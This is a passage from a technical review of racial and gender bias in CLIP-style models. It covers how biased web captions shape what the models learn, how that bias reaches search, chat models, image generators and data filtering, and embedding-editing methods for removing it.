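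A caption with a crime word may not describe a criminal. The person in the picture could be a detective, a judge, a victim or a minister commenting on an attack. The list also includes "battery", "conviction" and "warrant", which have meanings unrelated to crime. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how often captions describe people as criminals, but they are relevant to what CLIP learns, because its loss doesn't distinguish between these cases.

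The classifier could exaggerate the result for Middle Eastern people. The researchers found that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If the race classifier likewise relies on headscarves, military uniforms or desert scenery, it will label too many people in news photographs of wars as Middle Eastern.

The counts fit what Hamidieh and colleagues found in an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, where "terrorist" was strongly associated with Middle Eastern faces and "felon" more weakly with Black ones. The researchers write that the counts also confirm OpenAI's 2021 test. That claim is harder to accept, because the test gave White faces crime labels at the highest rate, and OpenAI trained its model on different data.

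Negative language follows a similar pattern. The team scored the captions with VADER, a program that rates text by its emotional words, and ignored captions with a neutral score. Of the remaining captions for Middle Eastern people, 40% were negative, the highest share of any group. Captions for men were negative more often than captions for women (33% against 21%).

The researchers also had a vision-language model describe each person, then looked for the topics most characteristic of each group. For Middle Eastern men these included Islam, weapons and the military. For White women they included pregnancy, flowers and surfing. Those topics have no particular connection with being White, which fits the idea of White people as the default group. Some matches are accidental. "Curling" ranked second for Black women, probably because the descriptions mentioned curly hair.

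### How well the counts predict a model's bias

Counting words can't show how much of a dataset's bias ends up in a model. To measure this for gender, the team took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they calculated the percentage of women among the matching images that showed only women or only men, and compared it with the word's association score in a CLIP-style model trained on LAION-400M.

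A straight line through the data explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's gender bias. The fit was best when the test photographs came from LAION. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on related data, the figure was about 64%. Fitting curves added only one to three percentage points. The unexplained variation may come from the training process or from indirect links, such as when two words often occur together but only one of them appears beside women.

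The team could not establish the same relationship for race, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. Suppose 100 usable captions contain a word. If about half of the pictures show women, the sampling error is 5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a male-dominated occupation from a female-dominated one. If a racial group makes up 2% of the people, we would expect two pictures of them, but anything from zero to five could be chance, so even a doubling of the group's share would be undetectable.

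The inconclusive result is therefore not evidence that racial bias has another source. The mechanism should be the same as for gender, and the crime counts point in the expected direction, but nobody can yet quantify how much of CLIP's racial bias the captions explain. The researchers suggest repeating the test with rebalanced data.

### What people leave out of captions

Captions can also affect a model through what they omit. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label people in 18,889 images from Google Conceptual Captions, an older collection of 3.3 million web images. Three workers judged each person's age, gender, skin tone, ethnicity, emotion and activity, and the resulting labels are called PHASE. White people made up 62.5% of those labelled, and no other group exceeded 10%. People with lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3) made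 up 79.7%, and people with darker skin made up 15.7%.

Garcia and colleagues then tested whether CLIP could match each image to its own caption. The correct caption was among the top five for 54.1% of images of people with darker skin, who were rarer in the data, and 50.6% of images of people with lighter skin. They suggest that caption writers often mention darker skin but not lighter skin, as earlier studies of image descriptions had found, and that the extra detail makes a caption easier to match.

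That explanation is plausible, but they did not check how often the captions in their dataset mention skin colour. Rarity might also help on its own, since a picture of an uncommon subject has fewer other captions that nearly fit. The 3.5-point gap is itself uncertain, because only 318 of the images showed people with darker skin, which gives it a sampling error of about 3 points.

The habit of leaving race out of captions for White people may help explain why CLIP treats them as the default group. If captions call a Black woman "a Black woman" and a White woman "a woman", the word "Black" becomes a strong clue to appearance, and "a woman" becomes the usual text for White women. The model then has few examples of "White" describing a person, and the word also describes shirts, walls and cars. This would produce the flat scores for "a photo of a White person" that Wolfe and colleagues found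 in their morphing test. Adding more photographs of White people would not help if their captions still left out the word.

### More data and larger models

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a larger dataset dilutes stereotypes. It compared 14 OpenCLIP models trained on either LAION-400M or the English part of LAION-2B, using the 597 neutral portraits in the Chicago Face Database and eight labels: the seven crime and animal labels from OpenAI's test, and "human being". The table shows the percentage of each group labelled "criminal" by models trained on the smaller and then the larger dataset.

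| Group | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 81 → 8 | 44 → 33 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 16 → 1 | 21 → 14 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 9 → 1 | 13 → 21 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 11 → 0 | 7 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

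In the two smaller models, more data made the label less common for every group except White women in ViT-B/16. In the large model, it became more common for every group. The paper's abstract gives the increases for Black and Latino men as 65% and 69%, but these are percentage points. For Black men, the rate rose to about six times its earlier level.

With the larger dataset, ViT-L/14 labelled Black men "criminal" more often, but "suspicious person" fell by 65 points and the share labelled "human being" hardly changed, so the model had mostly replaced one harmful label with another. For Asian men, "human being" rose by 50 points. It fell most for White women, by 56 points, followed by Latina women, by 41 points. Harmful labels as a whole therefore became much more common for those women, but not for Black men, who nearly all had one already.

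Birhane and colleagues also report that animal labels declined with more data, but these labels were close to zero in every model. Their chart shows drops of one or two points in ViT-B/32, each equal to about one face in its group.

The test's design partly explains the very high rates. The only harmless label was "human being", which is an odd caption for a portrait. The photographs may also resemble police photographs, because they show unsmiling people in identical grey T-shirts against a plain background. Neither fact explains why Black men had higher rates than White men in every model, since the labels and the setting were the same for everyone. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or a synonym for "human being" could reverse some results.

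The comparison can't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the datasets were filtered differently and the models also differed in batch size and length of training. LAION kept an image-text pair only if OpenAI's CLIP gave the image and text a high enough cosine similarity, and it lowered the minimum from 0.30 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for the larger dataset.

Al Sahili and colleagues varied model size, data size and data source in one study. The table gives each model's racial skew in crime labels, which is the average relative gap between pairs of racial groups. The figure in brackets is the percentage of all images that received a crime label.

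| Model | Training data | FairFace | PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million | 1.81 (8%) | 3.59 (3%) |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 5.28 (13%) | 1.54 (5%) |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 1.64 (6%) | 0.69 (8%) |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 2.76 (3%) | 2.18 (8%) |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 1.30 (5%) | 1.34 (7%) |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 4.02 (3%) | 4.64 (7%) |

For OpenAI's models, a larger encoder nearly tripled the skew on FairFace but more than halved it on PATA, so the direction of the effect depended on the test images. For models trained on LAION, the larger encoder had the higher skew in all four comparisons. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs raised the skew in three of four comparisons. The overall rate of crime labels barely changed, unlike the rate of "criminal" in Birhane and colleagues' large model. This difference may be due to the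 labels. Al Sahili and colleagues group all crime-related labels together, so a switch from "suspicious person" to "criminal" would not change their overall rate.

Some of the paper's conclusions don't match these numbers. Al Sahili and colleagues write that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION increases racial skew, but at equal size the LAION model has lower skew for crime in three of the four comparisons. They also write that every bias measure got worse with more LAION data, but the FairFace score for ViT-B/32 improved.

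The skew scores are unstable when few images get the label. At a rate of 3%, a model labels about 300 of the roughly 10,000 FairFace portraits as criminals, or about 40 per group if spread evenly. The formula divides by the smaller group's share, so a group with only a handful of labelled faces can produce a very large gap. The pattern for LAION models is consistent enough to take seriously, but it comes from only four checkpoints. It still rules out the idea that larger models or datasets reliably reduce racial bias.

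### Whether the choice of dataset matters more than its size

Larger surveys point to the source and selection of the data, but neither of the two main ones settles the question for race. Sarridis and colleagues studied 194 models but did not test race. They measured how well the models identify blond hair on men, who are seldom blond in the test data, and how well they recognise city and country cars when the background and nearby objects are misleading.

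The rank correlation between a model's size and its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 0.48 for hair colour but only 0.05 for cars. For dataset size, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.41. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst group of cars.

Data selection also mattered. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered web collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the models also differed in design.

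Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) did include race in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They ran 26 association tests on 131 models trained on 26 datasets. The tests measured whether a model placed one group closer than another to pleasant words or pictures. For race, they compared only European Americans with African Americans. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature of a model affected its scores.

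Only the training dataset had a statistically significant effect; model size, design and the number of training pairs made no clear difference. Compared with training on CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs, training on LAION raised the effect size by 0.33, on OpenAI's data by 0.35, and on the DFN datasets by 0.61. The DFN datasets are filtered by a data filtering network, a model trained to choose high-quality pairs. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for accuracy makes social bias worse.

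The regression does not support that conclusion for race, because it pools all the tests, including some that have nothing to do with people. Those tests measure whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects, and musical instruments more than weapons. They had the largest effects, and models with higher accuracy scored higher on them. DFN's high coefficient may partly reflect a stronger association between flowers and pleasantness in its models. A separate regression on the race tests would show whether the filter affects racial bias.

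The race results were mixed. When the tests compared photographs of people with words, which is how CLIP normally works, African Americans were on average closer to the pleasant words, the opposite of the usual human bias. In Wolfe and colleagues' morphed faces, similarity to the Black label correlated with unpleasantness, so the direction of the bias evidently depends on the models and the test.

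DFN data thus looks worst in one survey and among the best in the other. These results are compatible because one survey tests for stereotypes and the other measures accuracy on unusual groups. A filter that removes badly matched captions could help a model recognize that a man is blond and also teach it more definite associations, pleasant or unpleasant, so high accuracy on an unusual group doesn't show that a model is free of stereotypes.

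Ghate and colleagues suggest one reason why CC12M might produce less bias. Its makers replaced people's names in the captions with "person", which removed some information about social groups. Ghate and colleagues did not test this explanation by training models with and without the names.

### Balancing the data by reweighting

Existing models differ in more than their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the data's effect. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, avoided this problem by training more than 150 models on original and balanced versions of Google's WebLI data. They balanced perceived gender, not race, but the method works for any labelled groups.

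They distinguish two kinds of imbalance. Representation bias means that a group's share of the data differs from a target share, as when 80% of the people are men and the target is 50%. Association bias means that a label, such as an occupation, occurs more often with one group than with others. Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each training example a weight *q* so that both kinds nearly disappear:

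$$
\left|\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\right]\right| \le \epsilon_R, \qquad
\left|\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r\right]\right| \le \epsilon_D
$$

In these formulas, 𝔼 is the average over the data, and *π*ₖ is the target share for group *k*. *s*ₖ is 1 if the example shows group *k*, and *y*ᵣ is 1 if it has label *r*; both are 0 otherwise. The small tolerances *ε* set how much imbalance may remain. The left-hand condition corrects the group's share of the whole dataset, and the right-hand one corrects its share of the examples with each label.

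Suppose 100 examples show pilots, 80 men and 20 women, and the target is an even split. Each man contributes +0.5 to the right-hand sum and each woman −0.5, for a total of +30. If every man gets a weight of 0.25 and every woman a weight of 1, the men add up to +10 and the women to −10, so the total is zero and the association is removed.

With thousands of overlapping conditions, nobody can work out the weights by hand. M4 starts by giving every example the same weight, then goes through the data one example at a time. It keeps a penalty for each condition, raises it while the condition is violated, and uses the penalties to lower the weights of examples that make the violation worse. The researchers then kept each example with a probability equal to its weight. In their experiments, they could meet the conditions while keeping 90% of the data.

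The result depended on the kind of bias. To measure representation bias, the team had models choose between "man" and "woman" for ImageNet pictures, most of which show no people. Balancing the training data reduced the models' general preference for one gender. Data used at the end of training had most of the influence, even if it made up only the final 10%, so a developer could correct an existing model with brief fine-tuning.

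Association bias was harder to reduce. The link between gender and occupations in FairFace, UTKFace and a set of everyday photographs weakened in proportion to how long the model trained on balanced data, whether early or late in training, so brief fine-tuning would do little to reduce a stereotype.

A model can also learn a stereotype indirectly. Even if the training data shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, the model may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machinery and other captions may connect machinery with men. The team tried to prevent this by also balancing gender across related words such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because M4 could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

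Balancing the data improved image classification on average but hurt retrieval. The team traced both effects to the removal of pictures of people. ImageNet, which tests classification, contains few people, so the models had relatively more useful training data for it. Retrieval was tested on COCO, where more than 40% of the pictures show people.

The loss in retrieval disappeared in a later test with SigLIP, for which the researchers also filtered out poorly matched pairs. Balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%. The model ranked a correct COCO caption among its top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0% without balancing. For the most biased occupation on FairFace, the gap between how often the model chose men and women fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points, which means it still chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time.

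Tschannen and colleagues applied this filtering to SigLIP 2's training data, which shows that balancing is practical at the scale of 10 billion images.

### What balancing by race would involve

Balancing by race would be harder because some groups are small. If the smallest of seven groups made up 1% of the people with a racial label, a dataset with equal shares could keep at most 7% of those people. Removing only the association with crime would discard much less data. In LAION-400M, a developer could bring the rate of crime captions for Middle Eastern people close to the average by dropping about two-thirds of those captions.

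Even deleting those captions would require knowing who is Middle Eastern, and the classifier found no clear racial cues for more than half of the people. Errors in the labels would leave some of the association in place. The deletion would also remove ordinary news reports, which a search engine might need.

If captions rarely mention that someone is White, reweighting existing examples will do little to teach CLIP the word, so some work on data adds new material instead. *D3G* (2025) generates images of people from varied demographic groups to improve CLIP's zero-shot classification. But CLIP did not give the groups equal weight even when the generated images covered all of them. The researchers propose giving less weight to images of groups that CLIP favours. They suspect that the training data caused the imbalance but could not confirm it, because they used only OpenAI's model, whose training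 data is private.

Developers can also fine-tune CLIP on data from the field where they will use it. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) repeated such an experiment with Harvard-FairVLMed, a medical dataset. After fine-tuning, the models predicted more accurately for the groups defined by race, gender and ethnicity. But for the more evenly represented attributes, the gaps between groups in positive prediction rates and error rates did not consistently shrink. Results also varied widely between training runs, and the researchers conclude that the evidence for improved fairness is weak.

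## How the bias reaches search, image generators and new datasets

Most people who use CLIP do so indirectly, through other systems that include it. How much of CLIP's bias carries over to a system depends on which part of CLIP it reuses and what its developers add.

| Use | What developers reuse | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Image search | Both encoders | The collection of pictures |
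| Chat models that accept images | Image encoder | A trained connector and a language model |
| Image generators | Text encoder | The generator's own training images |
| Filtering of web data | Cosine between image and caption | The threshold and the pool of web pages |
| Automatic evaluation | Often the image encoder alone | The comparison images |

### Image search

A simple search engine ranks images only by their CLIP cosine similarity to the query, so a bias in the embeddings should appear directly in the results. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* tested this on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 and on BLIP-2, a related model from Salesforce. The study used 6,000 portraits of Asian, Black and White men and women, 1,000 per group. The portraits were photos from the Chicago Face Database and morphs between members of the same group.

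In the experiment closest to ordinary image search, the queries were sentences such as "This is the word happy", built from a list of about 20,000 words. For each sentence, the team used an association test to measure how strongly the model linked it with a group's faces. They then retrieved the 500 closest portraits and counted the group's share. Across sentences, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.78. (A rank correlation is 1 if both scores put the sentences in the same order, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

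Other experiments used portraits to retrieve sentences, or tested how well the models handled pleasantness in pictures unrelated to race. Across all 114 analyses, the correlation averaged 0.83, with a spread of 0.10. BLIP-2 had the lowest correlations, 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men in one experiment.

High correlations are expected here because both scores come from the same cosines. If a sentence has a higher average cosine with Black women's faces than with other faces, more of those faces will usually reach the top 500. The match is imperfect because the association test uses averages, while a search returns only the highest-scoring pictures. The researchers argue that the result isn't trivial, since the correlation differs between groups, but they acknowledge that their design doesn't fully establish cause. The finding is still useful to an auditor because, in an unmodified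 model, an association test predicts search results fairly well when both use the same pictures.

The researchers also conclude that bias carries over more strongly in larger models. With portraits of White women as queries, for example, the correlation was 0.78 in ViT-B/32 and 0.88 in ViT-L/14. But two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, and a higher correlation means only that the test predicts the results better, not that the bias is larger.

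Developers can balance search results by race without changing CLIP. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method. Instead of searching for "a photo of a doctor", the system runs one query for each racial group and returns an equal number of pictures from each. The method relies on CLIP's racial labels, so it may work poorly for "White", which adds little to a query.

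Ali and colleagues also warn against averaging bias over many queries. An earlier study found that, on average, 6.4 of the top ten results for gender-neutral queries showed men. But if "technician" returns mostly men and "home-maker" mostly women, the average can look balanced although both searches are biased. The same would happen with race if one group dominated the results for crime and another the results for science.

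### Chat models that accept images

A chat model can't use CLIP's image embeddings directly. In a common design, developers leave the image encoder and the language model unchanged and train a small network, called a connector, to convert the embeddings into the kind of vectors the language model normally receives for words.

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) used this design to test whether a more biased CLIP-style model produces a more biased chat model. They chose ten models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-3. They trained every connector on the same data, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions about images.

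Before this training, the team measured skew in searches of FairFace and gaps between groups in how often each model found an image's correct caption. Afterwards, they measured gaps between groups in the accuracy of the chat models' answers and the quality of their captions. They also measured how much the answers and captions depended on the gender or skin tone of the person shown. None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after training was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, between ethnicity bias in the original models and skin-tone bias in the chat models (*p* = 0.06).

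This is weak evidence that CLIP's bias disappears. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study would usually miss a moderate effect. The measures may also be too different to correlate. A model can return too many White faces for "a smart person" without being less accurate on questions about photographs of Black people.

Another result from the same paper supports this second explanation. The team sorted pictures of people into clusters, such as sports and music, and ranked 29 CLIP-style models by the size of their skin-tone gap in each. The ranking for watermarked pictures had a correlation of 0.56 with the ranking for the whole collection, but the correlations for sports, music and walking were between −0.08 and 0.23. The order of the models changes this much between kinds of picture even before any further training, so one would expect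 it to change greatly when the task changes too.

Ramos and colleagues prefer a different explanation: all the connectors learn to produce output that suits the same language model, so the ten systems become alike. To test this, they calculated the cosine between every pair of images in each system, then compared the lists across systems. The average similarity between systems rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it. That fits their account, but the similarity was already high, and bias in CLIP often depends on differences of a few hundredths in a cosine. Two systems could score 0.994 and still treat groups differently, and even if all ten had become identical, they could share the same bias.

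The search study and the chat study measure different things, so their results are compatible. The search study tests whether, within one unmodified model, the words or pictures with the most biased embeddings also get the most biased results. Ramos and colleagues test whether the most biased models are still the most biased after further training. They make this distinction in their review of earlier work, but their conclusion wrongly lists the search study among those in which researchers struggled to find a correlation. Developers can therefore learn a good deal from a CLIP model's bias score about a search engine built directly on it, but the score can't replace a test of a finished chat model.

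Finished chat models respond to race. Chen and colleagues edited only the faces in 48 photographs of people in six occupations, making versions of each with ten combinations of race and gender. They showed pairs of these pictures to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked which person seemed to earn more, be better educated or be more comfortable to approach. In the income comparisons, the models generally favoured White faces over Black ones and men over women. Black women often lost to nearly every other group. When the question was about safety, the models favoured women over men.

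The test can't show whether these judgements come from the image encoder, the language model or later training. Running it on the ten systems that Ramos and colleagues built would help, because these systems differ only in the image encoder and its connector.

### Image generators

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder but not its image encoder. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the embedding of the prompt. At every step it predicts the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and combines the predictions:

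$$
\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z)\bigr]
$$

Here *z* is the current noisy picture, *c* is CLIP's encoding of the prompt, and *s* sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. CLIP's associations affect the picture through *c*. If CLIP encodes "doctor" much like "man", *c* can steer the generator toward drawing a man. The generator learned what to draw for each encoding from its own training pictures, so they also affect the result. An *s* above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect and may also exaggerate a stereotype.

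In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (2023), Friedrich, Brack and colleagues looked for bias in the training data, CLIP and the generated images. They collected 1.83 million images of people in about 150 occupations from LAION-2B, generated 250 images for each occupation, and used a classifier to estimate the share of women in both sets.

For 56% of the occupations, the generated pictures were further from an even gender split than the training images. For 22% they were closer to it, and for the remaining 22% the gender shares in the two sets were within four percentage points of each other. The generator therefore doesn't simply copy the gender balance of its data. Teachers, for example, were almost evenly split in LAION but not in the generated pictures, while the imbalance among designers shrank. The comparison covers only gender, so these percentages can't be applied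 to race.

The team's test of CLIP included race, but that part of the test is weak. Images of White men were closer to science and images of Black women closer to the arts, with an effect size of 1.48, compared with 0.63 for men and women in general. The test used only three images per group, and six images can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the reported *p*-value of 0.05 is the lowest the test could produce. It also compared images with other images, so it measured CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use.

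The homoglyph study gives better evidence that the text encoder matters, because changing only the text embedding changed the culture in the picture. The test of "an American person" used another kind of generator, in which CLIP's image encoder also steered the drawing. Researchers could measure how much racial bias the text encoder contributes by training the same generator on the same pictures with different text encoders. Friedrich and colleagues say they can't attribute the increase in bias to any one component. CLIP also influenced their measurement of the training data, because they used its similarity scores to find the 1.83 million images.

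Their remedy, Fair Diffusion, leaves CLIP and the generator unchanged. It adds a third term to the formula above to push the picture towards one description and away from another. Friedrich and colleagues steered each picture at random, either towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse. This brought the typical share of women to within four percentage points of 50%, for occupations where men had dominated and for those where women had. They also show pictures in which the method varied ethnicity, but did not measure how reliably it does so. A user or developer must recognise which prompts need correcting and choose the target shares.

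### Choosing the next model's training data

Many web images have a poor description or none, so LAION and DataComp kept only the image-text pairs whose cosine similarity, measured by OpenAI's CLIP, was above a threshold. One DataComp filter used CLIP ViT-L/14 and a threshold of 0.243, which kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity.

A threshold can turn a small bias in the cosines into a larger difference in which pairs are kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that captions about crime have an average cosine of 0.25 with photographs of one group and 0.26 with photographs of another. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, a threshold of 0.28 keeps 23% of the first group's pairs and 31% of the second's. A new model trained on the filtered data would then get more examples that pair crime captions with the second group, even if such pairs were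 equally common for both groups in the original web data.

In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues repeated DataComp's filtering on 12.8 million pairs and compared how often different kinds of data passed. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Non-Western websites generally had lower pass rates than Western ones, though the gap was smaller when the researchers looked only at English text.

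The filter strongly favoured English captions. They made up 35.5% of a sample of the pool, and 48% of them passed, compared with 30% of all captions. That raises their share of the filtered data to about 57%. OpenAI trained CLIP mostly on English, so it often can't recognise that a caption in another language fits its picture. Filtering with CLIP therefore passes on the gap in cultural coverage that Pouget and colleagues measured in models trained only on English captions.

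The pattern was different for race. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, the filter removed those labelled Asian at the highest rate, followed by White, Latino and Black. Two-thirds of the faces were labelled White, yet they passed less often than the rarer Black faces. This doesn't fit the paper's broader conclusion that filtering tends to make rare groups rarer, although that did happen for gender, with 42% more images of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

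The racial labels are also uncertain, because they came from CLIP. The team matched each face to the five nearest portraits in the Chicago Face Database and gave it the most common race among them. On 160 portraits held back from that database, the method was right 90.6% of the time, but only 65% for Latina women. Web photographs are also harder to label than studio portraits. Still, the high pass rate for Black faces agrees with the finding by Garcia and colleagues that CLIP matched captions slightly better for people with darker skin. Captions that mention race could explain both results.

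Filtering can make the captions about a group more stereotyped even when the group keeps its share of the data. Hong and colleagues found signs of this for gender. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed the filter more often when they mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women. They could not make the same comparison for Black and White people, because "black" and "white" mostly described clothes.

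In LAION-400M, Middle Eastern and Black people appeared beside crime words unusually often. OpenAI's CLIP had already filtered this data, so part of the excess may come from the filter rather than the web pages. Counting the same words before and after filtering would show how much.

Hong and colleagues did not train a new model on the filtered data, and they note that differences in pass rates don't prove that CLIP treats groups unfairly, since some websites write better captions. A direct test would be to train one model on CLIP-filtered pairs and another on an equally large random sample from the same pool, then compare their racial bias. Sharing a filter evidently doesn't make models equally biased, since models trained on LAION data differ widely from each other and from OpenAI's models in how often they apply crime labels.

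### CLIP as a judge of other models

Researchers also use CLIP to measure bias in systems that do not contain it, or whose makers have not published how they work. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, applied it to OpenAI's video generator. They generated 3,660 five-second videos. Most of the videos of people used prompts such as "A video of the face of a doctor on a gray background". CLIP's image encoder embedded 20 frames from each video, and the average of these embeddings represented the video in association tests.

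Videos of White people were much closer to videos of pleasant things than videos of Black people were (*d* = 1.13). The gap was larger among men (1.41) and not significant among women. The team also measured whether the people in videos of 17 occupations looked more like Sora's White or Black people. The effect sizes had a correlation of 0.83 with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are White.

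For seven academic awards, the correlation with the percentage of winners who aren't Black was 0.99, but almost all the variation comes from the Nobel prizes for literature and peace. Of the other five awards, four have no Black winners and one has a single Black winner.

To check CLIP's results, the team asked people to count how many individuals looked White and how many looked male in each set of occupation and award videos. Where CLIP had found a significant bias, the human counts pointed in the same direction. Another 30 videos with more realistic scenes gave similar results. These checks support using CLIP as a rough guide to who appears in Sora's videos, but they don't confirm the size of any bias.

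The videos of doctors show how inaccurately CLIP can measure the size of a bias. Human raters saw a man in more than 27 of the 30 videos, yet CLIP's gender score was −0.04, which would normally mean no bias. Sun and colleagues suspected that clothing had skewed the score, since the doctors wore work clothes and the men and women in the comparison videos did not. When they compared the doctors with videos of male and female doctors instead, the score rose above 0.8.

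Nobody checked the pleasantness result in the same way. The researchers did show that CLIP's scores agreed with human ratings of subjects such as lakes, rainbows, war and rubbish dumps (a correlation of 0.91), but this doesn't rule out racial bias in its scores for faces. In Wolfe and colleagues' morphed portraits, the more closely a face matched the label "Black", the closer CLIP placed it to unpleasant words. CLIP's scores might therefore have shown a racial gap in Sora's videos even if Sora had depicted Black and White people in the same way. Running the test on real portraits with matched expressions and lighting would show how much of the gap comes from CLIP, and human ratings of the videos would provide a check independent of CLIP.

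CLIP is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same thing, because a constant error affects both and cancels out. When the team added a sentence to Sora's prompts asking for unbiased output free of stereotypes, the race score for janitors and postal workers moved from the White side of zero to the Black side. The direction of that change is believable, since the job and probably the clothes stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the extra sentence made the bias worse for jobs already associated with Black people. But a score of zero did not correspond to an even split for doctors and may not for janitors, so confirming that conclusion requires counting the people of each race in the videos before and after the change.

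## Debiasing by removing coordinates or directions from the embedding

Rebalancing the training data only helps if the model is retrained, which few developers can afford. A cheaper approach leaves CLIP's networks alone and edits the embeddings they produce, before a search engine or classifier compares them. The methods below try to find the part of an embedding that contains information about race or gender, then remove it or make it the same for everyone. The simplest methods change individual numbers in the embedding, and the more refined ones remove directions that involve all the numbers. Most were tested more thoroughly on gender than on race.

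### Deleting and overwriting coordinates

An embedding from ViT-B/32 is a list of 512 numbers, or coordinates. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, ranked the coordinates by how much each one reveals about the gender of the person in a picture. They used mutual information, which is zero if a coordinate *V*ᵢ reveals nothing about the gender *g* and rises as it reveals more:

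$$
I(V_i; g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p(V_i,g)\,\|\,p(V_i)\,p(g)\right)
$$

Their method, CLIP-clip, deletes the same 100 highest-ranked coordinates from every image and text embedding, then computes cosine similarity from the remaining coordinates.

To test deleting coordinates, Wang and colleagues removed all mention of gender from the captions of everyday photographs and used the captions as queries. On 1,000 COCO pictures, men's share of the gendered pictures in the top ten fell from about 63% to 60%, and Recall@10 fell from 88.0% to 86.0%. Deleting more coordinates was not a solution, because Recall@10 dropped to 34.2% when they deleted 400. In a second test, on Google Images results for 100 occupations, the average gap between pictures of men and women in cosine similarity to the occupation shrank from 0.0111 to 0.0064, though it grew for "doctor" and "police officer". They left racial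 bias to later work.

Deleting coordinates shortens the embedding, so a captioning model or image generator built for the full length can no longer use it. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) overwrites the coordinates instead. Its method, Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID), first trains a random forest to predict a person's gender or race from the embedding. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether a certain coordinate is above 0.03. The forest shows which coordinates contribute most to its predictions, and it can detect coordinates that are informative only in combination, which CLIP-clip's ranking misses.

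SFID replaces the 50 most important coordinates of every embedding with fixed values. Each value is the coordinate's average over the examples that the forest classifies with the least confidence. For a given query, a replaced image coordinate adds the same amount to every image's score, so it no longer affects the ranking, apart from a small effect if the system rescales the embeddings.

For gender, SFID did somewhat better than CLIP-clip. With ViT-B/32 on Flickr30K, SFID cut the average MaxSkew of the top 100 results from 0.172 to 0.074, while CLIP-clip cut it to 0.092. SFID barely changed recall. The scores varied by 0.06 to 0.10 between subsets of the data, so the difference in MaxSkew could be due to chance. SFID had little effect on the images Stable Diffusion XL generated for neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a nurse". On average, the more common gender made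 up 83.3% of the images for an occupation without SFID and 81.6% with it.

The same forest can learn the seven racial labels in FairFace, so the method isn't limited to gender. However, 50 or 100 coordinates may not contain most of what CLIP encodes about race.

### Why single coordinates are a poor target

Rotating all of CLIP's image and text embeddings together would change every coordinate but leave every cosine, and therefore the training loss, the same. Training therefore does not favor storing race in particular coordinates. Information about race is probably spread over many coordinates, each of which also contains information about other things.

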